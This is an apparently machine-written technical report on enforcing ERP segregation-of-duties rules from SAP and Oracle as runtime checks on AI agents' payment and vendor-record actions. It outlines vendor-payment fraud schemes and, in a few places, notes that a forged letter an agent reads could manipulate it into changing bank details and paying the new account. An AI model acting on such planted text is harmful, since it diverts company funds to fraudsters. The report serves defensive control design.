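# Turning ERP segregation-of-duties rules into runtime checks on AI agents

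## Segregation of duties in ERP systems and the arrival of agents

A company uses an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system to record its purchasing, payments, payroll and accounts in one database that its departments share. A buyer enters an order, a warehouse worker confirms the delivery, an accounts-payable clerk enters the vendor's invoice, and a payment run sends the money and updates the ledger. SAP and Oracle are two of the main suppliers. SAP has more than 400 million users, according to its chief executive, Christian Klein (Taylor, *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action*, 2026).

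An ERP system holds both a vendor's bank details and the means of paying that vendor, so companies use segregation of duties (SoD), which divides a process so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. *Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, gives examples: employees who maintain vendor records cannot also process invoices, and employees who order assets cannot confirm in the accounting system that the assets arrived. Many companies list such conflicts in a rule library and consult it when they decide what access to give an employee.

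In 2026, SAP and Oracle brought AI agents into these processes. Rules about the access a person may hold must now be used to judge each action an agent takes.

### Roles and authorizations

A person logs on to an ERP system as a user and gets permissions from roles, each of which bundles the activities that belong to a job. SAP's *Describing Authorizations*, a lesson for administrators, gives a purchasing example. Karen has a role for creating purchase requisitions, which are internal requests to buy something. John has that role too, along with one for releasing requisitions and one for customer service. A user's roles combine, and the role mechanism does not stop an administrator from letting one person both create and release requisitions, even though segregation of duties exists to divide pairs like this.

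Each role contains authorizations, which permit an activity on a range of data. An administrator defines an authorization by filling in its fields. In the example in SAP's *Maintaining User Authorizations with Roles and Profiles*, one field holds the activity (create, change or display) and another holds the group of records. One employee may then change every user account in a certain group, while another may only display accounts in other groups.

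When a user logs on, the ERP system loads her authorizations into memory. It checks them when she opens an application, and again inside the application wherever SAP's developers have protected an action or a piece of data. If an authorization is missing, the system blocks the action and shows an error message.

So a check does run while people work, but it only compares the authorizations an action requires with those the user holds. SAP describes all its authorizations as permissions, with no prohibitions. Under this scheme, an administrator can decide whether a clerk may pay vendors, but cannot let her pay every vendor except the one whose bank details she changed last week.

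### The fictitious-vendor fraud

Take a clerk who can do everything in accounts payable. The fraud runs in four steps:

1. The clerk creates a record for a vendor that does not exist and enters a bank account that he controls.
2. He enters an invoice from this vendor, preferably for services. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Know what to look for to prevent disbursement fraud* advises special attention to service vendors because physical goods leave an audit trail and services often do not.
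3. He includes the invoice in a payment run, and the company sends him the money.
4. He conceals the theft, which takes little effort. The ledger contains a vendor, an invoice and a payment that all agree, and if he also reconciles the bank account, nobody else has a reason to look.

If vendor maintenance is separate from invoices and payments, the clerk can still create a false vendor but cannot enter its invoice or start the payment. A colleague who handles payments would have to ask someone else to set up the false vendor, and that person could then ask who the vendor is. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Phantom Vendors* also recommends that someone outside accounts payable verify that each new vendor is legitimate.

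First Reference's *Segregation of duties and accounts payable* describes a variant that it calls easier than inventing a company. The employee temporarily changes a real vendor's bank details so that an electronic payment goes to the employee's own account. This takes only two duties, vendor maintenance and the creation of payment files. A review of new vendors would miss the fraud because the vendor is real and already on file. Detecting it requires checking changes to existing vendor records or the account numbers that received the payments.

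The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, that the association's members investigated. Billing schemes, which include shell companies, made up 508 cases (21%), with a median loss of USD 90,000 and a median duration of 14 months. Re-routed vendor payments fall under check and payment tampering, which made up 243 cases, with a median loss of USD 114,000. Both categories are wider than the frauds described here. Billing schemes, for example, also include inflated invoices and personal purchases, so the figures give a sense of scale but not the number of cases involving fictitious vendors.

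Separation forces a would-be thief to find an accomplice, and asking a colleague to join in is itself dangerous. Two people who divide the duties can still agree to steal together, and 49% of the cases that ACFE studied involved more than one perpetrator. Those cases also caused larger losses, with a median of USD 324,000 for groups of three or more, compared with USD 55,000 for a person acting alone.

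### When companies check for conflicts

SAP's Access Control product compares users' access with a rule library. SAP recommends running this comparison with each request for new or changed access. SAP PRESS, the company's book publisher, says the software can analyse a request when the employee submits it and again when the approver handles it. In the standard sequence for designing a role, an administrator defines the role, sets its authorizations and analyses the access risk before requesting approval and generating the role.

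Periodic reviews follow. Managers confirm or remove their employees' access, managers or risk owners do the same for known conflicts, and role owners confirm that each role still has the right content. SAP PRESS describes the whole programme as getting clean, staying clean and staying in control.

All of these checks examine the access a person holds. They detect can-do conflicts, in which a user has access to both sides of an access risk. When a clerk posts a payment, the ERP system runs the authorization check described above but does not consult the rule library. SAP does offer alerts on the use of conflicting access, but only after a user has executed it, when the payment may already have left. A company may also require a second person to approve payments above some amount. That control acts on the payment itself, but it usually depends on the amount and document type, and the approver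 may never learn that the payee's bank account changed a week earlier.

### What this leaves to human limits

Months can pass between a company granting access and an employee misusing it. Companies have tolerated this gap for decades, partly because employees work under limits that are not in any rule library.

A clerk handles a limited number of records in a day, so a fraud usually grows slowly enough for a periodic review to interrupt it. In the cases that ACFE collected, billing schemes cost their victims about USD 6,400 a month. Frauds discovered within six months had a median loss of USD 40,000, compared with more than USD 1.1 million for those that lasted over five years. A quarterly review works reasonably well against theft at that pace but poorly against software that can process a quarter's payments in an afternoon.

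A clerk who changed a vendor's account last week will probably remember it when she pays that vendor, and if the change request looked odd, she has a second chance to question it. An agent may perform the two actions in separate sessions, with nothing from the first available in the second, so the combination can occur without anyone planning or noticing it.

ACFE argues that active efforts to detect fraud also deter it by raising the perceived chance of getting caught. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators, and 54% of cases went to law enforcement. Detection also relies on human behaviour. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. In addition, 84% of fraudsters displayed at least one behavioural warning sign, such as unusual closeness to a vendor or refusal to take vacations. An agent has no job to lose, and since it never takes vacations,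 refusing them can't serve as a warning sign.

An AI agent has no debts and no use for stolen money, so it lacks the usual motive for fraud, but it can still make mistakes or be manipulated. If the same agent updates vendor records and pays invoices, an outsider who sends a forged letter about a "new bank account" needs no accomplice in the company. Companies were protected against this kind of attack by a second person who telephoned the vendor, not by fear of discovery, because an honest clerk can fall for the letter too.

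### Agents and runtime checks

In this report, an AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out through tool calls. A tool call is a single request to an outside system with named arguments, such as a request to pay a vendor with the vendor number, amount and currency as arguments. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for them.

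In May 2026, SAP announced more than 50 assistants that would coordinate over 200 specialized agents across finance, procurement and other functions (SAP, 2026). SAP's guide to the event listed an accounts-payable assistant, planned for June, and one that classifies vendors and monitors their risk, planned for September (SAP, 2026). Customers can also build their own agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. In October, SAP began rolling out Joule Work, the interface where users assign tasks to these agents, to all its customers.

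Oracle's equivalent is closer to the moment of payment. The agent in Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution* schedules and submits vendor payments using the access of the person who works with it, and needs that person's confirmation before it acts. Oracle states that the agent operates within the customer's existing segregation-of-duties framework and does not bypass access controls. This is a safeguard, but only as strong as that framework. If the company checks for conflicts when it grants access rather than when someone acts, the same is true for the agent. The confirmation helps against a wrong amount or date, but it does not bring in a second person if the agent changed the bank details for the same user who confirms the payment.

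*How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes an agent's authority as the main risk, greater than that of invented figures. An agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines in one identity the powers that companies spent decades separating.

One possible answer is a runtime check, in which a program outside the model decides, before a tool call executes, whether to allow it, refuse it or send it to someone for approval. A company can instruct a model to respect segregation of duties, but the model can misapply the instruction, and text it reads while working can override it. A check outside the model does not depend on the model's judgement.

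### Ana, her agent and vendor V-204

In this invented example, Ana, an accounts-payable clerk, delegates part of her work to an agent. On 3 March the agent changes the bank details of vendor V-204. On 10 March it proposes paying V-204 EUR 48,000.

The payment may be legitimate, since vendors do change banks and the company may owe this one EUR 48,000. But a diverted payment would leave the same two entries in the system, so a company would want someone other than Ana to review the payment before it goes out.

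Ana's access check does not help here. If she once asked for access to both vendor maintenance and payments, the analysis reported a conflict, and the company either withheld one of the two or accepted the conflict with a mitigating control, a documented check such as a monthly review of bank changes. If she asked for only one, the analysis found no conflict. Either way, the result stays the same until her access, the roles or the library change. Running the analysis on 10 March would give the same result as on 9 March, and the same result for V-204 as for every other vendor, because the analysis does not take the vendor, the amount or the events of 3 March as inputs. The ERP system's own authorization check does run on 10 March, but the payment passes if the account the agent uses has permission to pay.

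Unlike the access check, a runtime check could look up the last change to V-204's bank details before the payment executes, find that Ana's agent made it seven days earlier, and hold the payment for a colleague's approval. To build such a check, a company first has to work out how to turn an entry in the library into a test on a single payment. This includes deciding which past actions count, which tool calls correspond to the actions named in the library, and whether to treat Ana and her agent as one person.

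The company also has to decide what to do with the exceptions it has already granted. A manager who accepted Ana's conflict because of a monthly review assumed a clerk's pace of work, but a strict runtime rule would block payments the manager had knowingly allowed. The company's auditors have to judge whether they can rely on the check, so they need to know who can change its rules, what evidence it leaves and whether it worked on every payment in the year.

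## What a rule library contains

SAP's *Building a Rule Set*, a training lesson on its Access Control product, describes an access risk similar to the one in Ana's case. A user can maintain vendor master data (vendors' records and bank details) and also start payment runs. An auditor would recognise the danger from that description, but the software needs much more information before it can find users who fit it.

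### One access risk, level by level

The top level of an SAP library is a rule set, which groups risks from several business processes, such as procure-to-pay, the chain from a purchase order to the vendor's payment. Each risk names one or more functions, and each function lists the actions and permissions an employee needs to perform it. In the lesson's example, the functions are Maintain Vendor Master Data and Process Vendor Invoices. The second name does not quite fit a risk about payment runs, since a clerk may be able to enter invoices without being able to pay them. In a live library, the listed actions and permissions, not the titles, would determine which activity the risk covers.

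An action is what a user opens to do the work. It is often a transaction code, the short code that starts a screen in SAP. ME21N creates a purchase order and ME22N maintains one, so SAP PRESS's *Rulesets in SAP Access Control* puts both in the function for maintaining purchase orders. An action can also be a browser application (the older Web Dynpro kind or the newer Fiori kind) or an OData service, which Fiori applications use to read and write data.

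Libraries add permissions to the actions to separate changing data from displaying it. Transaction SU01, for maintaining user accounts, counts towards a risk only if the user also holds the authorization object S_USER_GRP, a group of fields that SAP checks together, with activity 01 (create), 02 (change), 05 (lock) or 06 (delete). A help-desk employee who can only display accounts (activity 03) does not trigger the risk.

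A user has a can-do conflict when, for every function in the risk, she holds at least one action and the permissions that action requires. In Boolean terms, the rule joins the actions within each function with OR and joins the functions with AND.

Some business departments prefer to write rules in terms of roles, for example that nobody may hold both General Accountant and Payment Run. Folkerts, Edwards and Sieg (2023), in *Access Risk Management in SAP*, call role names smoke and mirrors. Administrators can change what a role contains, or copy it under a new name, and a rule based on role names does not detect the change. Such a rule would also miss a single role that grants both sides of the conflict. Folkerts and colleagues recommend defining a risk as closely as possible to the way the system grants access, which in SAP means authorization objects and values. A definition this precise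 fits only the system it was written for.

### Three types of risk

The vendor example is a segregation-of-duties risk, which needs at least two functions. SAP has two other types of risk, each with a single function. One is the critical action risk, which concerns an activity that is dangerous whatever else the user can do. SAP's lesson on its cloud access governance product, *Preparing the Setup of Access Analysis Service*, gives configuring a production system as an example.

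A critical permission risk consists only of authorizations, with no actions. One example is the right to administer background jobs. Folkerts and colleagues describe a more alarming one, Debug Replace, which lets its holder alter data from inside any transaction or make the system ignore a missing authorization, so no list of screens could capture the risk.

Neither of these types involves a second duty, so a check on them needs no record of earlier actions.

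### Levels, owners and control objectives

Each risk also has a description, a level, an owner and a control objective, which people use to decide what to do about a conflict. These fields don't affect whether the analysis finds one.

SAP's cloud product comes with four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical), and customers can add their own. In the tools that Folkerts and colleagues know, each risk has only one level, which rates the damage that misuse could do to the organisation. They warn against deriving a general response from it, because the right response also depends on the system and on which employees have the access. The level alone therefore doesn't justify blocking every payment that touches a "critical" risk.

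The risk owner is the person who answers for the damage if someone misuses the access. Folkerts and colleagues insist that the owner be a natural person. Large companies may need several owners for one risk, because responsibility for posting invoices is often divided by company code, SAP's unit for a company with its own accounts. *Important/interesting new IAG features released in 2024 and 2025* (Duvva, 2025) describes a feature that uses attributes of the risk and the user to choose which owner must approve an access request.

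The control objective is what controls on the risk should achieve, such as protecting assets or keeping the accounts complete and accurate. The description should explain how misuse would cause harm, but often it doesn't. Folkerts and colleagues compare two real descriptions for the combination of posting invoices and running payments. One only repeats the two activities. The other explains that a payment run may settle unauthorized invoices that have no link to any delivery, that the balance sheet would then be wrong, and that the company might breach section 239 of the German Commercial Code. The second is more useful to someone who has to judge a particular payment.

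A risk can belong to several rule sets, and companies use this to phase risks in. Folkerts and colleagues describe a company that first cleaned up its roles and users, then added the finished risks to a rule set named Rollout Done. It applied only that set when it assigned roles to users.

### Connector groups and risks that span systems

The same code can mean different things in different systems at a large company. Folkerts and colleagues give the example of a custom transaction, ZF_POSTINGS, that posts financial documents in one system and shows an overview of postings in another. SAP therefore links every action and permission to a connector group, a named set of connections to target systems. The rules SAP delivers for S/4HANA, its current ERP product, belong to a group called SAP_S4A_LG. A customer can add its own systems to this group or, to modify the rules, download them and upload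 them again under a group of its own (SAP, 2020).

A conflict can also span systems. If a company maintains vendor records in a central master-data system and runs payments in its finance system, neither system shows a conflict by itself. SAP gives each function an analysis scope, either single system or cross system, which determines whether the function can be part of a cross-system risk.

*Benefits and Challenges of Implementing Cross-System SoD Monitoring Using SAP GRC* (Pandya, 2022) describes a development bank where the delivered rules did not help much. The bank wanted to check its staff's access across SAP and four other systems, including its treasury software and the SWIFT payment network, but the library covered only SAP's finance and procurement systems. The project team listed every permission in each of the other systems, documented the functions, such as creating a vendor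 or processing a payment, and combined the functions into risks. The project took about ten months. The software can detect a cross-system risk only if it can match a person's accounts, and it failed to recognise some user IDs in the other systems that did not follow the bank's standard, so the team corrected them by hand.

According to Duvva, SAP has since added rule sets for the expense product Concur, for S/4HANA together with the personnel product SuccessFactors, and for financial closing.

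### How one risk becomes thousands of rules

Before it analyses anyone's access, the software expands each risk into rules. A rule is one combination of actions, one from each function. For example, a risk might pair maintaining purchase orders with managing goods receipts, with two transactions in each function. Combining each purchase order transaction (ME21N and ME22N) with each receipt transaction gives four rules.

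In general, if a risk has *n* functions with *a*₁, *a*₂, … *aₙ* actions and applies to *s* systems, then

number of rules = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *aₙ* × *s*

SAP's help pages give the example of a risk called P086. It has three functions, with 21, 46 and 34 actions, in a company that runs three versions of SAP, which gives 21 × 46 × 34 × 3 = 98,532 rules. With only the first two functions, there would be 2,898. Ten more actions in the third function would add 28,980. SAP allows at most 1,679,615 rules per risk, which is one less than 36⁴, so the software presumably numbers the rules with four characters, each a letter or a digit.

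A contributor to SAP Community, SAP's user forum, writes that SAP advises against risks with more than two functions because the number of rules slows reporting. Risks that combine more functions also catch fewer people. The same post contrasts companies that treat each pair of purchasing duties as a risk with companies that combine order, approval, invoice and payment in a single risk. The single risk flags only employees who can do all four, so it misses a clerk who can enter an invoice and pay it.

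These counts cover actions alone. An analysis of permissions multiplies them again by the combinations of authorization fields and values. In an example from SAP Community, the numbering follows the same steps, from risk F001 (about a fictitious ledger account) to action rule F001001 to permission rule F00100101. Edits to a function don't affect the analysis until the rules are regenerated, so SAP PRESS recommends scheduling rule generation frequently.

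Listing every combination makes sense for working out what a user could do with all her access. When an agent proposes an action, a check only has to find the functions that contain it. For P086, that means searching 101 actions per system (21 + 46 + 34) instead of 32,844 combinations.

### Organizational rules

SAP PRESS gives the standard example of a false conflict. A user has one role for posting vendor invoices (transaction FB60) in company code 1000 and another for changing vendor records (FK02) in company code 2000. An analysis that ignores company codes reports a conflict, although she cannot do both in either company. An organizational rule filters out such results.

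SAP recommends these rules only where a company has deliberately separated duties by organizational unit. They slow the analysis considerably, and a badly built rule can hide real conflicts, which SAP considers worse than reporting false ones. According to SAP Community, very few companies need them, because most use roles to control what data a user can reach. Folkerts and colleagues, however, consider them very important, especially for companies with shared service centres, and expect staff to stop trusting a tool that lacks them.

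The filter can miss conflicts involving bank details. A vendor record in SAP has a part for each company code and a general part, shared by all company codes, that holds the bank accounts. Suppose Ana maintained vendors for company code 2000, with authorization for the general part, and paid vendors for company code 1000. If V-204 sold to both, an organizational rule could drop her conflict even though she could change V-204's bank account in one role and pay money into it in the other.

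SAP has a second filter, called supplementary rules, for restrictions the authorization check does not cover. The analysis looks up the user in an additional table and includes or excludes them based on the entry.

### The delivered library as a template

Few companies write a rule library from scratch. SAP delivers rule sets for S/4HANA and its older ERP product, as well as for its customer-management software and its HANA database, and describes them as a template for customers to adapt. According to SAP PRESS, SAP advises customers to give new risks and functions names that begin with, for example, Z and to leave the delivered ones unchanged. Customers can then load SAP's updates and compare them with their own version.

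Published figures for the size of rule libraries are rough. Frank Rambo, a manager at SAP, wrote in Mastering SAP that the standard set for Access Control 5.3, a much older release, had several hundred risks across SAP, Oracle, PeopleSoft and JD Edwards software. Saviynt, a competitor, has more than 240 risks in its library for S/4HANA alone, according to its *AAG Risk Ruleset for SAP S/4*. People can review a few hundred risks one by one, but nobody could review the generated rules that way.

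Many companies seem not to adapt the template at all. InsideSAP Asia's *The Hidden Benefits of Customising Your Organisation's SAP Access Risk Rule Set* reports a survey by Soterion, which has a commercial interest in the subject, in which more than half of the companies still used the vendor's standard set. An unedited library cannot list transactions that a company wrote itself, and Folkerts and colleagues have never met an SAP system without custom additions that affect authorizations. At least one customer has also complained to SAP that three delivered risks include a transaction that only displays data.

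SAP will end mainstream maintenance of the current release, 12.0, in 2027. The successor keeps Access Control as a core module, according to ERP Today's *SAP GRC for SAP HANA Update Signals Real-Time Processing Shift*.

### Oracle's access models

Oracle builds its rules from access points, which are roles or privileges that let a user work with data. A set of related access points forms an entitlement, the closest equivalent to an SAP function. Christie (2026), in *Oracle Fusion Cloud Risk Management Using Advanced Controls*, explains how an administrator arranges filters on access points and entitlements into an access model. Filters placed one above another are joined by "and", and those placed side by side by "or". A model with one level detects sensitive access, much like SAP's critical actions, and a model with two or more levels detects conflicts of duties.

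Three entitlements of 30 access points each produce 27,000 combinations to analyze, and Oracle allows at most three entitlement filters in a model. A model's results are temporary. When an administrator is satisfied with the model's logic, she deploys it as a control, which keeps a permanent record of each violation and assigns someone to resolve it.

Conditions serve the same purpose as organizational rules. The condition "Within Same Business Unit Equals Yes" keeps only conflicts that occur inside one unit, and a global condition applies to every model that uses the same data source. As in SAP, the filter is only as reliable as the boundary it uses. Christie describes a user who manages receivables for Brazil and payables for Italy but sees both units' data on the payables invoice page because of other security settings. A filter based on the user's assigned units could drop a conflict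 that the user can exploit.

Oracle also lets an administrator define an access point by its path. The same privilege may let a user change data when it comes through one role but only read data when it comes through another, so a rule can name the path that matters. SAP distinguishes changing from reading through the activity code in the permission.

In a 2019 data sheet, Oracle advertises a library of over 6,000 entitlements and access points. Customers assemble controls from these parts, so the figure is not comparable to SAP's several hundred risks.

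| What it expresses | SAP | Oracle | Tied to one system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger to the business | Access risk | Access model or control | Not in its wording |
| A business task | Function | Entitlement | The name no, the contents yes |
| A way to perform the task | Action | Access point | Yes |
| Limits on activity or data | Permission | Path and data assigned with the role | Yes |
| Exemption for separate units | Organizational rule | "Within same" condition | Yes |
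| The systems covered | Connector group | Data source | Yes |

### Business meaning and technical detail

An accountant who had never used SAP could read the upper levels of its rule library and agree or disagree with them, because the risk, the control objective and the function names describe a danger in any company that pays suppliers. The old 5.3 library covered procure-to-pay in all four vendors' products. The development bank used SAP's rules as a guide for systems unrelated to SAP, though it had to write the permissions itself.

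Actions and permissions do not transfer like this. The SAP transaction code FK02, for example, has no meaning in Oracle. Folkerts and colleagues point out that S/4HANA checks different authorization objects and values from the older ERP product, so a permission may not even carry over in an upgrade.

In the invented example, Ana's agent maintained vendor master data on 3 March, whether it used FK02, a Fiori application or an OData service. A check that relied on the library's technical lists would detect the change only if someone had added that route to them. The function is also broader than the risk, because it includes correcting V-204's telephone number as well as replacing its bank account.

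## What counts as a conflict once actions are judged one by one

An agent that both maintains vendor records and pays vendors might change thirty records and make two thousand payments in a month, and almost every pairing of a change with a payment would be harmless. To judge a single payment, a company needs a definition of which pairs count as conflicts, and the rule library does not contain one.

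### Holding access and using it

The test for a can-do conflict has a short formal version. Let *A*(*u*) be the set of actions that user *u* can perform with all the permissions they require. For a risk *R* with functions *F*₁ to *F*ₙ:

CanDo(*u*, *R*) is true if, for every function *F*ᵢ, at least one action in *F*ᵢ is also in *A*(*u*)

The formula considers only access, and most people who could combine two duties never do. *How to Revolutionize and Harmonize Compliance Processes over SOD Access* (Patel and Scaramucci, 2023) compares the number of people who could with the number who did for five purchasing risks. Patel and Scaramucci work for Protiviti, a consultancy that installs software for finding such conflicts, and they present the figures as typical results.

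| Risk | Users with access to both sides | Users who performed both | Conflicting transactions | Value in USD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain suppliers and process their invoices | 208 | 4 | 1,040 | 5,149,290 |
| Maintain suppliers and process payments | 22 | 2 | 269 | 452,517 |
| Process invoices and process payments | 37 | 3 | 3,469 | 11,509,010 |
| Process purchase orders and invoices | 221 | 1 | 8 | 600 |
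| Process purchase orders and payments | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values are the amounts involved in conflicts, not losses. They have little relation to the number of people with access. The risk with the most users (221) involved USD 600, while a risk with 37 users involved USD 11.5 million.

A user can also perform a conflict without ever having an access conflict. Patel and Scaramucci point to a user whom the periodic access analysis missed because the user's access had changed. Someone who loses one duty in May and gains the conflicting one in June never holds both at once, but can still change a vendor's account in May and pay the vendor in June. The same could happen with an agent that gets access for one task and loses it when the task ends.

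### A test on pairs of events

A did-do conflict is a relation between events. An event, for this purpose, is an entry in the system's records that shows who acted, what they did, to which record, which fields changed and when. For a risk with two functions, events *e*₁ and *e*₂ conflict if all of the following hold:

1. *e*₁ performs *F*₁ and *e*₂ performs *F*₂.
2. *H*(*e*₁) = *H*(*e*₂), where *H* gives the duty-holder, the person or set of linked identities to whom the company attributes the event.
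3. *k*(*e*₁) = *k*(*e*₂), where *k* gives the record that links the two sides, such as the vendor number.
4. *m*(*e*₁) and *m*(*e*₂) are both true, where *m* tests whether the event is material, meaning that it could contribute to the harm the risk describes.
5. |*t*(*e*₁) − *t*(*e*₂)| ≤ *W*, where *t* is the time of the event and *W* is the length of the window.

With three or more functions, the test needs one event from each, and the window runs from the earliest to the latest.

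In the invented example, *e*₁ is the change to V-204's bank details on 3 March and *e*₂ is the payment of EUR 48,000 on 10 March. Both actions involve the same vendor, a new bank account is a material change, and seven days is within any sensible window. A later section covers whether Ana and her agent count as one duty-holder under *H*, so *H* stays a parameter here. On 10 March the payment is still only proposed, so a runtime check has to treat it as though it had already happened.

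The fifth condition uses the absolute difference between the times, so the order of the events does not matter. A bank change made after a payment cannot redirect that payment, but it can be the second half of a fraud, when the thief puts the vendor's real account number back. Both orders are also dangerous for the related risk of maintaining vendors and entering their invoices. If the agent enters an invoice on 1 March and changes the bank account on 3 March, while the invoice is still unpaid, the money will go to the new account. A company can stop checking one order for a particular risk if it is sure that order is harmless.

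### Security research on separation by history

The conditions on the duty-holder and the record go back to research on computer security. Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial and military security policies made separation of duty one of two main defences against fraud and error. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes separation of duty as dividing a process into steps and having a different person perform each one. In Clark and Wilson's formal model, a security administrator had to maintain this division by hand when granting access, which in effect fixed who could do what.

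*Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) moved the rule to the record itself. Each record has an expression listing the steps that people may carry out on it, and the expression turns into a history as they do so. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the example of a check voucher, which a clerk prepares and a supervisor approves before a clerk issues the check. Once Tom has prepared a voucher and Dick has approved it, their names replace the roles in the expression. Each step needs a different person, so the system stops Tom from issuing that check, but he may issue checks for vouchers that other clerks prepared. Sandhu reports that Clark and Wilson considered this kind of control so difficult that a standard should at most make it optional. He thought it needed new mechanisms but was not terribly hard.

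Sandhu stores a full history only for short-lived records such as vouchers. An account may receive hundreds of entries, so its record keeps only the steps that happen once, such as its creation. This is enough to prevent Dick from approving checks for an account he created, a rule much like the one against creating a vendor and paying it. It would not be enough for V-204, because bank details can change any number of times. The record would show who created V-204 but not who changed its bank details on 3 March.

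In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland explained why fixed roles are too rigid. In their example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. An officer with time to spare may help with a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself. They therefore proposed object-based separation, under which a user may act on a data item only if he has performed no other transaction on it.

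Simon and Zurko collected the variations that existed by 1997 and added a more general one, history-based separation. The table applies all five to Ana's agent, assuming it works in separate sessions on 3 and 10 March.

| Variation | What it forbids | Effect on the payment to V-204 | Effect on a vendor the agent never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Membership of both roles | Prevents it | Prevents it |
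| Simple dynamic | Use of both roles at the same time | Allows it | Allows it |
| Object-based | A second action by the same user on the same record | Prevents it if a payment counts as an action on the vendor record | Allows it |
| Operational | Roles that together cover a complete business task | Depends on what the company includes in the task | The same |
| History-based | Performing the complete task on the same record or set of related records | Prevents it if the company defines the task as changing the bank details and paying | Allows it |

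Simple dynamic separation works poorly here because an agent can finish one session and start another with a different role, though the rule might stop a clerk who keeps both screens open. Operational separation has a less obvious weakness. If the company defines the task as maintaining the vendor, entering the invoice and paying it, an agent that cannot enter invoices passes the check, even though it needs only the other two duties to divert a real vendor's payment.

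Simon and Zurko represent history as a matrix of users, actions and records, in which each cell shows whether a user performed an action on a record. This is enough to check conditions 1 to 3. The matrix would record that the agent changed V-204 but not which field it changed or when, so conditions 4 and 5 need more data.

Nash and Poland, and later Sandhu, let a second authorized person take over a step that someone else performed, like crossing out a signature on a form and signing in its place. If a colleague took over the 3 March bank change this way, Ana's agent could pay V-204 without a conflict. This is useful only if the colleague checks the new account before signing, and neither scheme enforces that check.

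Sandhu also considered fully automated processing, in which programs make the decisions. Even then, he kept separate programs for preparing, approving and issuing, and required that no single programmer could modify all three. This works when a program's code determines its behaviour. An AI agent also acts on text it reads while working, so a forged letter could lead it to perform conflicting duties even if different people had built each tool it uses.

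### What auditors found in transaction data

Companies have tested for did-do conflicts for years, usually by downloading a period's data and searching it. *The lessons learned from did-do analytics on SAP*, an article in the audit firm KPMG's magazine Compact, describes how such searches go wrong. It arranges the analyses in levels, starting with the can-do analysis of authorizations at level 1. The next level uses the log of transactions that users started, which SAP usually keeps for only two or three months. The log is weak evidence, because an employee may have opened a transaction by accident or only displayed data in it.

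Level 3 searches the business data for users who performed both sides of a conflict, even if on different documents. Level 4 requires both actions to be on the same document, as the predicate does with its condition on the record. Compact warns that level 3 produces false positives, since a user who created one order and approved another has broken no rule. It still recommends level 3 for deciding whose access to remove, because level 3 takes less work and users who can combine duties across documents can often do so on a single one.

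That argument doesn't help with individual payments. If an agent changes thirty vendors' bank accounts in a month and pays two thousand vendors, every payment after its first bank change is a conflict under level 3, but only payments to those thirty vendors are conflicts under level 4.

#### One risk, eight searches

Matching the records is laborious because one risk can require several searches. Compact splits the risk of combining the creation or maintenance of vendors with the creation or maintenance of their invoices into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conflicts, each with its own search. The conflicts differ by whether the vendor was created or changed, whether the invoice was created or changed, and whether SAP stores the invoice in its materials management or its financial accounting tables.

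A search for new vendors reads the vendor tables (LFA1, LFB1, LFBK and TIBAN). A search for changed vendors also needs CDHDR and CDPOS, where SAP logs changes. Invoices come from RBKP and RSEG in materials management and from BKPF and BSEG in financial accounting, and searches for changed invoices also need the change log. The result for the risk combines the results of all eight searches. Searches for changes should leave out record creation, which the other searches already cover.

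SAP generates 98,532 rules for the risk P086, compared with these eight searches. The searches start from what happened to the data, so they need no list of the transactions that could cause it. According to Compact, they often find custom transactions missing from the company's rule library, and documents that users created through Fiori applications without holding the corresponding transaction codes. A runtime check that identified a bank change by its effect on the vendor record would have the same advantage.

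The data is less reliable on who acted. Many of the conflicts are recorded under system users such as WF-BATCH, an account SAP uses to run workflows. A posting under that name may have begun with a person in another application, so the search may count two people as one user, or one person as two.

#### Fields, periods and steps

Compact rates a change to a vendor's address as low risk and a change to its bank account as high risk. It suggests reporting a vendor change only if it affects key fields such as the bank account or the payment terms, since many changes just correct contact details. This restriction is the materiality condition *m*. A company has to define *m* for each risk, because payment terms affect when a vendor is paid but not where the money goes.

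A search also fails if it covers too short a period. An analyst who examines January's payments using only January's data will miss a bank change made in December. Compact advises loading at least the last three months of changes to master data, or the whole previous year, and limiting the download to changes with a financial impact to keep it manageable. Transaction data must also cover a longer period, because an employee may approve an invoice a month or more after entering it. These figures concern how much data to load, not how long an old bank change remains dangerous, so they are a poor basis for setting *W*.

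Finally, Compact recommends testing only consecutive steps and steps that directly involve master data. For example, some organizations forbid one person to both create purchase requisitions and process payments. Finding a case where someone did both is slow, because an analyst has to link the requisition, order, invoice and payment, each in its own tables. The risk is also less likely to materialise, because other controls usually sit between the two steps. The pair in Ana's case qualifies for testing because a bank account is master data.

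The recommendation assumes that different people carry out the controls in between. If one agent enters the order, matches the delivery and posts the invoice, those controls may provide no independent check, and a company should then also compare the two ends of the process, even if the search is awkward.

Compact also cautions against treating every match as fraud. The company gave these employees the access and may have trained them in both tasks, and a small local finance department may be unable to assign the tasks to different people.

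### Products that find conflicts afterwards

SAP's alerts are the closest thing to a standard feature for detecting conflicts that users have performed. According to Mastering SAP, an alert appears when a user executes two conflicting actions or a single critical one. This test is cruder than the predicate. SAP notes that alerts work only at the transaction level, without checking authorizations in detail. They also don't check conditions 3 and 4, so a user who orders goods one day and records the receipt of a different order the next day still triggers an alert.

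The alert job reads the same log of started transactions that Compact describes as weak evidence. Mastering SAP's *Enhanced Alerts in SAP Access Control 10.x* recommends running the job every hour and says someone has to examine by hand what the user changed. Mastering SAP's *Monitor Alerts in Risk Analysis and Remediation* advises against using these alerts continuously, because they are meant to help set priorities while a company cleans up its access.

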